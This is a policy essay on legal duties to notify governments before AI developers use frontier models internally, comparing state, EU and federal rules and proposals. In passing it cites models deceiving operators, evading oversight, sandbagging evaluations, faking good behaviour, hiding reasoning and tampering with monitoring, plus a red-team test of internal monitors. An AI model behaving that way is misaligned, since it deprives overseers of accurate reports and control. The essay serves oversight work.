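The Code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. For covered models, it addresses internal use in more detail than SB 53 does. As Pistillo describes, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and continue developing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The risks they must consider include the model's ability to automate AI research. They must also prepare a Model Report describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop or oversee other models, and outlining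 how they plan to develop the model further over the next six months.

When the Model Report is due depends on the same dispute over the Act's scope. Kwon and Casper explain that it is due when a developer places a model on the market, and that for internal systems the main document is a general safety framework. A released model's report could therefore describe internal use that began months earlier. If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, putting a model into service internally could count as placing it on the market. The report might then be due when internal use begins, which would make it the closest existing equivalent to an internal-use notice.

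Signatories report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the Commission, and this duty can apply before a model is released. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it receives, including trade secrets.

### Federal arrangements depend on release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, access can last up to 30 days before public release. National security agencies use a classified process to decide which models the order covers and to assess them. The order focuses mainly on cybersecurity because the newest models can find and exploit software faults unusually quickly.

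Participation is voluntary. The order creates no licensing requirement, mandatory safety test or government veto, and developers keep control of their release dates. It calls for protections for confidential information, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but the government may give access to "trusted partners" outside federal agencies. The order builds on earlier voluntary testing arrangements between developers and the Department of Commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles them.

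WilmerHale describes no duty triggered by internal use. Developers may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, but officials would learn of it early this way only if the company approached them. If the model that staff began using on January 5 were due for release on June 1, the 30-day window would open on May 2, almost four months into internal use. California's March 31 summary could arrive before federal officials had any access. A model that the company never meant to release would have no release date to count the 30 days back from.

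In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the framework dealt with internal use.

| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | What does the developer provide? | Who receives it? | Is it confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Public framework; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Cal OES receives the summaries | Summaries exempt from public records law |
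| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, for large developers with a model at least partly in the state | Public framework; summaries; company disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries confidential, but the office may share them within government |
| Illinois, mostly from January 1, 2027 | Yes, for large developers | Summaries and company disclosure statement; public framework and annual audit from 2028 | State emergency management agency; attorney general also receives the redacted audit report | Summaries exempt from freedom of information law; redacted audit report public |
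| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed, especially for models | Notification of powerful models; safety framework; Model Report; incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | Act requires the Commission to respect confidentiality |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | No duty tied to internal use | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies and possibly trusted partners | Order calls for protections |

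### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill that Congress has not enacted. They identified three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

The first gap is uncertain scope. California and New York both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, and Illinois has since adopted the same term, but none of them defines it. It could depend on how long staff have used the model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on its work. If 20 engineers spend a month using a model to write code for the next one, their employer could plausibly call that either extensive use or a small trial.

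The second gap is that a system can change between scheduled checks. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March, it may have quite different abilities, although the company considered each change too small to report. One assessed model can also become several, as teams adapt copies to their own work. The EU Code handles this better than a quarterly schedule because it calls for an updated report when a model's capabilities materially change, for instance because it gains access to more tools. But the developer judges whether a change is material, much as the President judges whether a change to a covert action is significant.

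The third gap is that regulators may not find out about internal models. They can learn about a released model from user complaints, outside research and press coverage, but an internal model may produce none of these. Kwon and Casper point out that this can make oversight circular, because a regulator may need information about a company's models to show that the law applies, but can't demand that information until it has shown this. Registration in New York and Illinois partly solves the problem by making companies identify themselves. It helps little with firms as prominent as OpenAI or Google, because officials already know these firms exist and need to know which models their staff are using.

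The Illinois audit requirement, enacted after Kwon and Casper wrote, could narrow this third gap by giving an outsider access to the company's records, but it would do much less about the first two. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own definition of extensive use, but the law provides no other definition for the auditor to apply. A duty to notify government before internal use would have the same problem unless it specified when that use begins.

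## Could the United States require such notices, and which attempts came closest?

Congress could probably require AI developers to notify the government before they use a model internally, provided the notices stay confidential and are mostly factual. It has not done so, and none of the main federal proposals since 2024 ties a filing to the start of internal use. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 came closest on timing, because companies would have reported their plans months ahead. A clause in a House bill from July 2026 comes closest in form, although it applies only when a company supplies a model to someone else.

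### The 2024 Commerce rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, proposed the rule to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planned to within six months. Companies acquiring a very large computing cluster would also have had to notify BIS. BIS thought the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies.

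The notification would be a short email to BIS listing what the company planned to do. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the planned training, the protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws. BIS could also ask about anything else relevant to a model's safety or to national security.

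Suppose the rule had been in force in March 2025 and a company had decided that month to start a training run on August 1. Its April 15 notification would have had to include everything it planned to do until October 15, so BIS would have learned of the run 108 days before it began, and even longer before anyone could use the model internally. A covert action finding, by contrast, can reach Congress on the morning of the operation.

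The quarterly schedule, however, would have let companies report training after it had begun. A company that decided on May 1 to start training on June 1 could have waited until July 15 to report it. The rule also did not specifically require companies to report when staff would start using the finished model, or for what. BIS could probably have requested this information under its general power to ask questions about safety, but companies would not have had to provide it unless BIS asked.

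BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. One section lets the President demand information from companies, including for studies of whether US industry can support the military. BIS argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software would build frontier models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and how reliable they were. BIS had already used this power in January 2024 to send developers a compulsory survey.

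The argument is stronger for counting the companies that train large models, which looks like an industrial study, than for a duty meant to reveal that a developer might be losing control of its own system. That duty looks more like safety regulation, which a company could say Congress never authorised in the Act. Two Supreme Court decisions would help the company. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of major economic and political significance, and *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The government could reply that asking a few firms for information is a modest step, and that the Act's wording on information is very broad.

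President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, so no court had to decide the question. The revocation removed the instruction BIS was carrying out but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. A later President could therefore try again, as long as Congress keeps the relevant section in force, but the next President could undo that attempt too. Congress put the ban on retroactive findings into a statute so that a later President could not simply revoke it.

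### A bill about incidents and dangerous abilities

Of the proposals, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, has the list of recipients most like the Gang of Eight. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the bill. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers, and covered developers would have a week to report certain events and discoveries. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform ten members of Congress.

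Those ten are the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. The bill leaves out the ranking members, who lead the minority party on each committee. If one party controlled both houses, it would hold eight of the ten places, whereas the Gang of Eight always has four from each party. The ten would split evenly only if different parties controlled the House and the Senate. The information would also reach Congress second-hand, through a department that answers to the President.

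Developers would report attempts by a model to deceive its operators or evade their oversight, thefts and credible attempted thefts of model weights, and incidents in which only luck prevented harm. They would also report some capabilities before anything had gone wrong, such as the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. Starting to use a model internally would not trigger a report.

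Because the bill requires reports about capabilities, it could sometimes give earlier warning than a notice tied to internal use. If Commerce had designated Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic would have had to report within a week of learning that the model's cyber abilities met the bill's description, even if no employee had yet used it for work. OpenAI might also have had to report the deception it found in GPT-6.1 Astra. Moran's bill excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the behaviour indicates what the model would do in deployment. California's exclusion has no such exception.

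The provision on AI research covers evidence that a model "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. An engineer who tells a model to write training code has prompted it, so the provision, read literally, could miss the ordinary way companies use AI to build AI, however much it speeds up the work.

A company could use a model internally for years without reporting it, provided the model showed none of the listed behaviours or abilities. This gap would matter most where a developer had failed to notice what its model could do. The President, by contrast, must sign a finding even for a covert action that seems harmless.

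### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced a much larger bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and move much of California's system to the federal level. A large developer would have to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. The bill omits California's qualifier "extensively", so a company could not avoid describing that decision by calling its use a small trial.

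The framework would still describe a general method. To learn of actual internal use, the Under Secretary would depend on a confidential summary of the developer's risk assessments, due every three months or on another schedule both sides agree to. This is nearly the same as California's rule and has the same faults. The bill doesn't require the summary to include a model's name or the date its use began. It does improve on California's rule by requiring the Under Secretary to review each summary, which Cal OES doesn't have to do. But the bill's specific rules against false statements cover only the public transparency report, the company's registration and its reports on outside assessments, not these summaries. A company that lied in a summary could still be prosecuted under a separate federal statute, which makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency.

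The transparency report is due before or when a developer deploys a new model. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't trigger the report. One exception somewhat resembles an internal-use notice. A company that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone publication if it sends the report to the Under Secretary no later than the day the confidential deployment starts.

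This exception has most of the features of a finding. The report concerns one model, reaches the government in confidence by the time the secret use begins, and requires nobody's consent. It would also include the results of the developer's risk assessments, which a finding need not contain. Commerce would have this report by the day a company secretly gave a model to a defence contractor. But if the company gave the same model to 2,000 of its own engineers, Commerce might wait three months for a summary that didn't mention it.

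Congress could remove most of that difference by adding internal use to the definition of "deploy". It would also have to rewrite the exception, or the company would have to publish a redacted report on every new internal model unless it could show that security obligations required secrecy.

The duties on internal use would apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The revenue threshold is far below California's, but a company with no product to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, could still be exempt no matter how much it spent.

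Under the bill, a licensed outside organisation would also continually assess how the very largest developers manage risk, including the risk from internal use. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's internal use. Smaller developers would not be continually assessed this way, so the Secretary would have to learn of such a risk from another source, such as a summary or an incident report.

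Neither H.R. 9477 nor H.R. 9925 has become law. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, though members could introduce them again.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

Some advocates would measure what internal models do instead of recording when their use starts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats internal use as a form of deployment throughout. It covers companies that have begun training a model at the 10^26 threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so a well-funded company without customers would qualify.

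The group modeled its reporting scheme on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires public companies to file accounts every quarter and to report major events within days. AI developers would file quarterly figures on how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing power used for work that AI systems do autonomously and the share of that work people check. A company that discovered a material change would have four business days to file an extra report. Nearly all of this information would stay confidential.

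Say a company's researchers start using a new model on January 5, 2027. On Friday, January 22, managers discover that it is running most of the experiments that people used to run. The extra report would be due on Thursday, January 28, more than three weeks after the researchers started, but it would describe a change that the company could only have guessed at in a notice signed on January 4. The argument for collecting such figures is that they could show whether AI research is starting to speed itself up. At present, companies hold this evidence and have good reasons to keep it private.

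The group's blueprint could also lead to advance notice less directly. It would require each developer's safety framework to state when the company notifies federal authorities about a given risk, and the regulator would set minimum standards for frameworks. The regulator could arguably use those standards to require notice before internal use, even if Congress had not specified it.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models and more examination of them before deployment, "both internally and externally". They wanted inspection as well as notice. By late October the group had proposed a framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use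 AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Others have proposed related measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research, and to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) recommends a committee of both houses to address the same risks. The committee could eventually receive notices, but creating it wouldn't oblige anyone to send them.

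The Senate has focused on other measures. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a disclosure bill from Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce requirements on certain AI companies. Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A power to block models would go well beyond anything Congress has over covert action, but the government would not necessarily learn about models that a company never tries to release.

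| Proposal | What requires a filing? | Would it arrive before internal use? | Must a named person sign it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 2024 | A very large training run or computing cluster, current or planned | Usually, because training comes first | No signer specified | Still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | An incident, near miss or dangerous capability | Only if testing reveals the danger early | No signer specified | Introduced, not enacted |
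| FRONTIER Act, internal-use summary | A three-month or other agreed schedule | Only by chance | No signer specified | Introduced, not enacted |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint | A quarterly schedule, or a material change in research automation | Only by chance | An officer answers for the framework, but no signer specified for filings | Proposal for legislation |

### Could a company refuse on free speech grounds?

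Congress would have little trouble showing that it has the power to legislate on this subject. The Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power covers local activity that forms part of a national market. A developer that buys chips from other states and builds models to sell nationwide falls well within that power. The First Amendment raises a harder objection, because it restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak.

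Courts allow many compulsory disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in a lawyer's advertisements. Developers would point out that an internal-use notice isn't an advertisement, and that the Court has since been stricter. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about services the state offered, including abortion.

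A confidential filing should fare better in court than a published one, because the company does not have to convey the government's message to the public. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted similar reasoning in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). An investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the SEC, but the court upheld the requirement, treating it much like the many other reports that government needs to do its work. The SEC had not yet decided whether to publish the holdings, and the court did not rule on that question.

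Keeping the notices confidential wouldn't guarantee that the requirement survived in court. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names secret. The case concerned freedom of association, which a company describing its software can't easily invoke. But the majority also objected that California demanded the names from every charity and seldom used them to start an investigation. A regulator that collected AI notices and left them unread would invite the same criticism.

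A 2024 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is more worrying for a notice law. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the state those assessments on request. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were for officials and not the public. Its decisions bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

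The government could distinguish that case fairly well. California was making companies judge whether other people's speech was harmful, which pushed them towards censoring it. A notice about an internal model would cover what the model does, such as whether it can change the company's production code or has tried to switch off its monitoring. That is more like a drug company reporting trial results than giving an opinion about what children should read.

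The strength of that answer depends on what the notice must contain. The date use begins, the systems the model can reach and the results of completed tests are facts, but a declaration that internal use is "necessary", or that its risks are acceptable, is a judgement on which experts disagree. A presidential finding centres on a determination of necessity, which may be the part a private company could most easily challenge. A carefully drafted law could require the signer to state what the company decided and who decided it, without prescribing the opinion.

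Congress could also separate the duty to report confidentially from any duty to disclose publicly, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other. Under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, for example, the FTC would set separate standards for what developers must give the agency and what they must make available to the public, as Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) describes it.

### Trade secrets

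A notice might reveal information valuable to competitors, such as how well an unreleased model performs or how a company has automated its research. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the agency had explicitly promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted the data in return for permission to sell the product, knowing that the agency might disclose it.

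AI developers would say they are in a stronger position than Monsanto, because they receive no licence in exchange for a notice and need no permission to use their own software. They could also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them.

In both cases the problem was disclosure beyond the agency. Companies would have a much weaker takings claim against a law that kept notices secret. Even a successful claim might leave the reporting duty in force, because the usual remedy for a federal taking is compensation. Federal law already makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential business information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in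 *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

Moran's bill explicitly exempts reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws and preserves any trade secret rights in them. The FRONTIER Act protects less. Its express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers the outside verifiers' reports but not the internal-use summaries, which would have to rely on the general exemption. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the summaries, and the bill doesn't expressly override their states' public records laws. A company might reasonably fear that a document meant for a few officials in Washington would reach dozens of state offices.

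No statute can guarantee that outsiders won't steal the filings. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into the Secretary of Commerce's email account. The following year, the Commerce Department proposed that developers send their quarterly notifications by email, though it recognised that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The risk of theft seems a more serious objection than the constitutional one, and it is a reason to keep technical detail out of the notice and let officials inspect it at the company.

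### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. Several of the federal proposals would do this, so replacing state laws with a weak federal duty could leave governments knowing less about internal use than they do now.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the bill would cover most of what they do. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to apply to laws already in force, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep.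 Trahan's office names all three laws as the kind of statute it targets.

A state duty to report internal use might partly survive. The bill's list of forbidden subjects mentions developing, training, evaluating and releasing a model, but never using one internally. A state could therefore arguably still require a developer to report that staff will start using a model on a certain date, though that is the least useful part of the notice on its own. If the state also required the model's capabilities or test results, the bill would almost certainly forbid it, because the list covers both where they relate to catastrophic risk.

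The bill could also leave developers with no duty to report internal risks to any American government for nearly six months. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for the summaries. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California might lose its power to demand summaries that day, and the federal channel might not open until August 28.

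Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case. A developer uses one model across the country, and by January 2027 it could owe similar summaries to three state agencies with different forms and schedules. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a Vermont requirement to report health claims, as applied to employers' self-insured plans. It reasoned partly that many separate state reporting systems would burden plans that already had federal reporting duties. One federal office with experts and secure facilities might also handle secret information better than three state offices.

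Opponents answer that only the state laws are in force. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories urged Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would excuse a company from a state duty only where a federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well, and in October the group criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic, partly over preemption. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 House draft that paired disclosure of catastrophic risks with a three-year ban on state laws targeting the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that members of both parties supported the draft but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within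 hours of its release.

Congress could probably impose such a ban. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) prevents it from ordering state legislatures not to pass laws, but allows preemption that gives private parties rights or duties under federal law. The FRONTIER Act regulates developers directly, so its clause should pass that test.

Until Congress acts, the executive branch's preference for voluntary arrangements does not by itself override state requirements. The Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that preemption must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, and the June 2026 executive order is neither. A developer could still argue that a state notice law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state even though they mostly affected farmers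 elsewhere, and it would be harder still for a company whose engineers use the model in San Francisco.

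## What would trigger a notice, what would it say and who would sign it?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer to an internal-use notice than any of the federal proposals. It would have required a developer to send the state attorney general a statement within 30 days of first using a covered model for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the statement, which had to assess the harm the model could cause. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53, which has no such duty.

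The statement could have arrived a month after use began, so it wasn't advance notice. But it is a good starting point because its drafters had to decide what counts as use, what an officer can honestly state about a new model and who should sign.

### Choosing the trigger

A trigger has to specify which models developers must report and when the duty arises. Computing power is a reasonably good way to identify the models, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, California's Department of Technology must consider similar qualities when it recommends new definitions: how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

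A model can be powerful without crossing a threshold, though. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to stay below one. A developer can fine-tune (train further) a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a finished model spend more computing power on each answer. The last needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24, a hundredth of California's threshold, in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

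A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in two years, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models starts to cover ordinary ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want any legal threshold to be easy to change, and define frontier AI by performance no more than a year behind the best. But even a well-chosen computing threshold can't determine when a notice is due, because a training run may pass 10^26 operations while nobody is using the model.

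A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a relative version in the reporting standard they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their standard covers any system that poses more risk than anything the developer has already released. The system might pose more risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The baseline changes as developers release new models, so nobody has to revise a number. The standard would also cover a helpful-only copy of a model already on sale, which a computing threshold wouldn't distinguish from the original. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing, so on a natural reading every capable model it used would be covered.

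The developer makes the comparison using its own tests, which is a weakness. Models sometimes underperform on tests deliberately, and a company that delays testing also delays finding out whether a model is covered. A law could reduce the problem by presuming that every model above a computing threshold is covered unless the company shows that the model is no riskier than those it has already released.

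The number of internal users would be better included in the notice than used to trigger it. A trigger based on that number would be simpler, since a company can read it from its access records, but the riskier use would often have fewer users. Five executives with sole access to the company's best model are closer to the feared concentration of power than 2,000 engineers with a coding assistant. An AI agent that starts copies of itself may have hardly any users.

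A trigger based on how the model is used fits the dangers best. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define the models of concern by "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They drop the usual condition that the model be available only inside the company, because they think a model's freedom inside the training process matters whether or not customers can buy it.

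If the duty applied only to unreleased models, a company could end it by releasing a model while its staff kept a version with wider permissions. It would probably be best to choose which models are covered by computing power or relative capability, and to base the deadline for notice on a model's first privileged task. SB 1047 had a similar structure. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it counted its deadline from a model's first use beyond training and evaluation.

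### When testing becomes use

A company that wanted to delay notifying the government could give a new model to 300 engineers in January, ask them for weekly feedback and call this an evaluation until June. The word "exclusively" in SB 1047 blocks the simplest version of this, because an engineer who uses the new model to fix a real bug isn't only evaluating it. The bill's word "reasonable" also helps, although a court might take years to decide how long a reasonable evaluation lasts.

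Kwon and Casper suggest looking at function instead of labels: whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. One practical test would be what happens to the output. If engineers score the model's code and delete it, they are testing the model. If they merge the code into the company's software, or train another model on data it produced, they are using it, whatever the project is called. The company's records of changes to its code would usually show which they did.

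Kwon and Casper concede that functional tests depend on the company's own account. They mention a mechanical alternative, a limit on the total computing power spent running a model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think companies probably track computing power carefully for cost and planning, though sorting it by purpose is harder.

A computing limit looks more useful as a backstop than as the main trigger, because it would be hard to set well. Suppose the limit were 10^24 operations, 1 percent of what it took to train a model at California's threshold, and the model used 2 trillion operations per token (a word or part of one). Staff could run 500 billion tokens through the model before reaching the limit. If 500 engineers each used 20 million tokens a day, that would take 50 working days, by which time the company might depend on the model. A limit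 a hundred times lower would be reached in half a day, but a thorough safety evaluation might exceed it too.

Some companies already review models at a point that would suit a notice. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal deployment. If the notice were due after such a review and before staff got access, the signer would have fresh results to report.

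### When a changed model needs a new notice

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of training, and staff may switch from one to the next within days. Maheshwari and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that an early version of Mythos Preview was available internally from February 24, 2026. A notice signed that day might not have described the model Anthropic announced on April 7. If every checkpoint needed a notice, ten companies that changed models weekly would together send 520 a year. If only a new product name required one, a company could avoid sending notices by keeping the name when it changed the model.

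Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A smaller change would have produced a "derivative", which needed no new statement if the developer had filed one for the original. Suppose a company added 2 × 10^24 operations of training a week from January 5, 2027. It would reach 3 × 10^25 on April 20, but the bill left unclear whether the weeks should be added together. It also didn't require a new statement for changes that involve no training, such as letting the model alter the company's monitoring software.

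Maheshwari and colleagues ask instead whether a change undermines the argument that the model is safe. Under their proposal, adding one tool, fixing a bug or rewriting the standing instructions doesn't alone bring a system into scope. But if the risk from the model's abilities, inclinations or opportunities has grown since the last report, the developer should send an update within 14 days. A quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever came first. Companies would also report each new privileged use, even if they think their earlier safety argument covers it. Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent reports might tempt companies to rush.

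Both schemes leave the developer to judge what is significant. A notice could narrow that discretion by stating limits, such as how long the model may run unsupervised, which systems it may change and how much further training it may receive. Exceeding any of them would require a new notice. If a developer set limits so generous that it never reached them, an officer would still have signed a statement that the developer was prepared to go that far, and a regulator could ask why.

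### What to disclose, and what disclosure risks

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories. The first, capabilities, covers how an internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skill and what share of the company's internal computing it uses. This could help outsiders judge how dangerous the model might be and how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. But it could also reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. If rivals learned that a company had shifted computing power towards internal research, they might feel pressure to do the same.

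Usage covers what tasks the model does, how long it works without human steering and how much of its work people review. Officials could use these facts to estimate how far an internal accident might spread. Companies might worry about exposing their methods, or about the reaction if people learned that they review very little of the model's work.

Under "safety mitigations", a developer would describe its monitoring and controls, and how hard it had tried to defeat them. Outside experts could then look for weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description could also help a thief or a misaligned model that gained access to it.

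Governance covers which uses are prohibited, which staff have access and how the company plans to respond to alarming behaviour. It is directly relevant to insider risk and to how few people control the model. The drawbacks of requiring companies to disclose it are less obvious. A company that must disclose unflattering findings may stop looking for them, and one with weak practices may excuse them by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

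Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality can manage most of these risks, with summaries for the public and details for regulators or trusted outsiders. That seems right for trade secrets but is less convincing for a company's reluctance to look for problems, because a regulator's bad opinion can hurt a company as much as the public's.

The IAPS standard asks for an argument as well as information. Under it, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that internal use is acceptably safe. The case deals separately with a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and with an insider who misuses, steals or tampers with one. For each threat, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity:

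| | The model misbehaves | An insider misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at coding and cyberattack; ability to recognise tests or hide its reasoning | How much the model adds to what public models could do for someone building a weapon |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; past misbehaviour | Staff vetting; security violations; how the company handles worrying conduct |
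| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring and human review | Who has access, and whether the company logs what they do |

Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to weaken first as models improve. They think arguments about motive will matter most in the long run, which is a problem because models sometimes fake good behaviour. They would have the developer show that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI already poses, rather than prove that there is no risk. That baseline could rise, since each risky public release would make the next internal model easier to justify.

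A full safety case is too long for a notice, and some of its evidence doesn't exist until staff have used the model. Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures: how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply, what behaviour the company watches for and how it will respond, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company can supply the first three before use begins. The fourth measures work already done, so at that stage the company can only state its plans.

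They considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave that a lower priority. This may be sensible for their periodic reports, but the start date is essential in an advance notice, because without it nobody can tell whether the notice came before the model was used.

| Short notice before use | Longer report some weeks later |
|---|---|
| Model, checkpoint and relation to public models | Full test results and methods |
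| Start date, planned tasks and permissions | Actual tasks, and the share of work that people reviewed |
| Approximate number of people with access | Vetting and access controls, in a separate confidential annex |
| Misbehaviour already seen; tests not yet run | Incidents during use; results of the delayed tests |
| Safeguards in place and the limits on use | Complete safety case, with the strongest arguments against it |

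This division also keeps the short notice almost entirely factual, because the judgement that the risk is acceptable goes in the later report. That should help the notice survive a free speech challenge.

### What a signature adds

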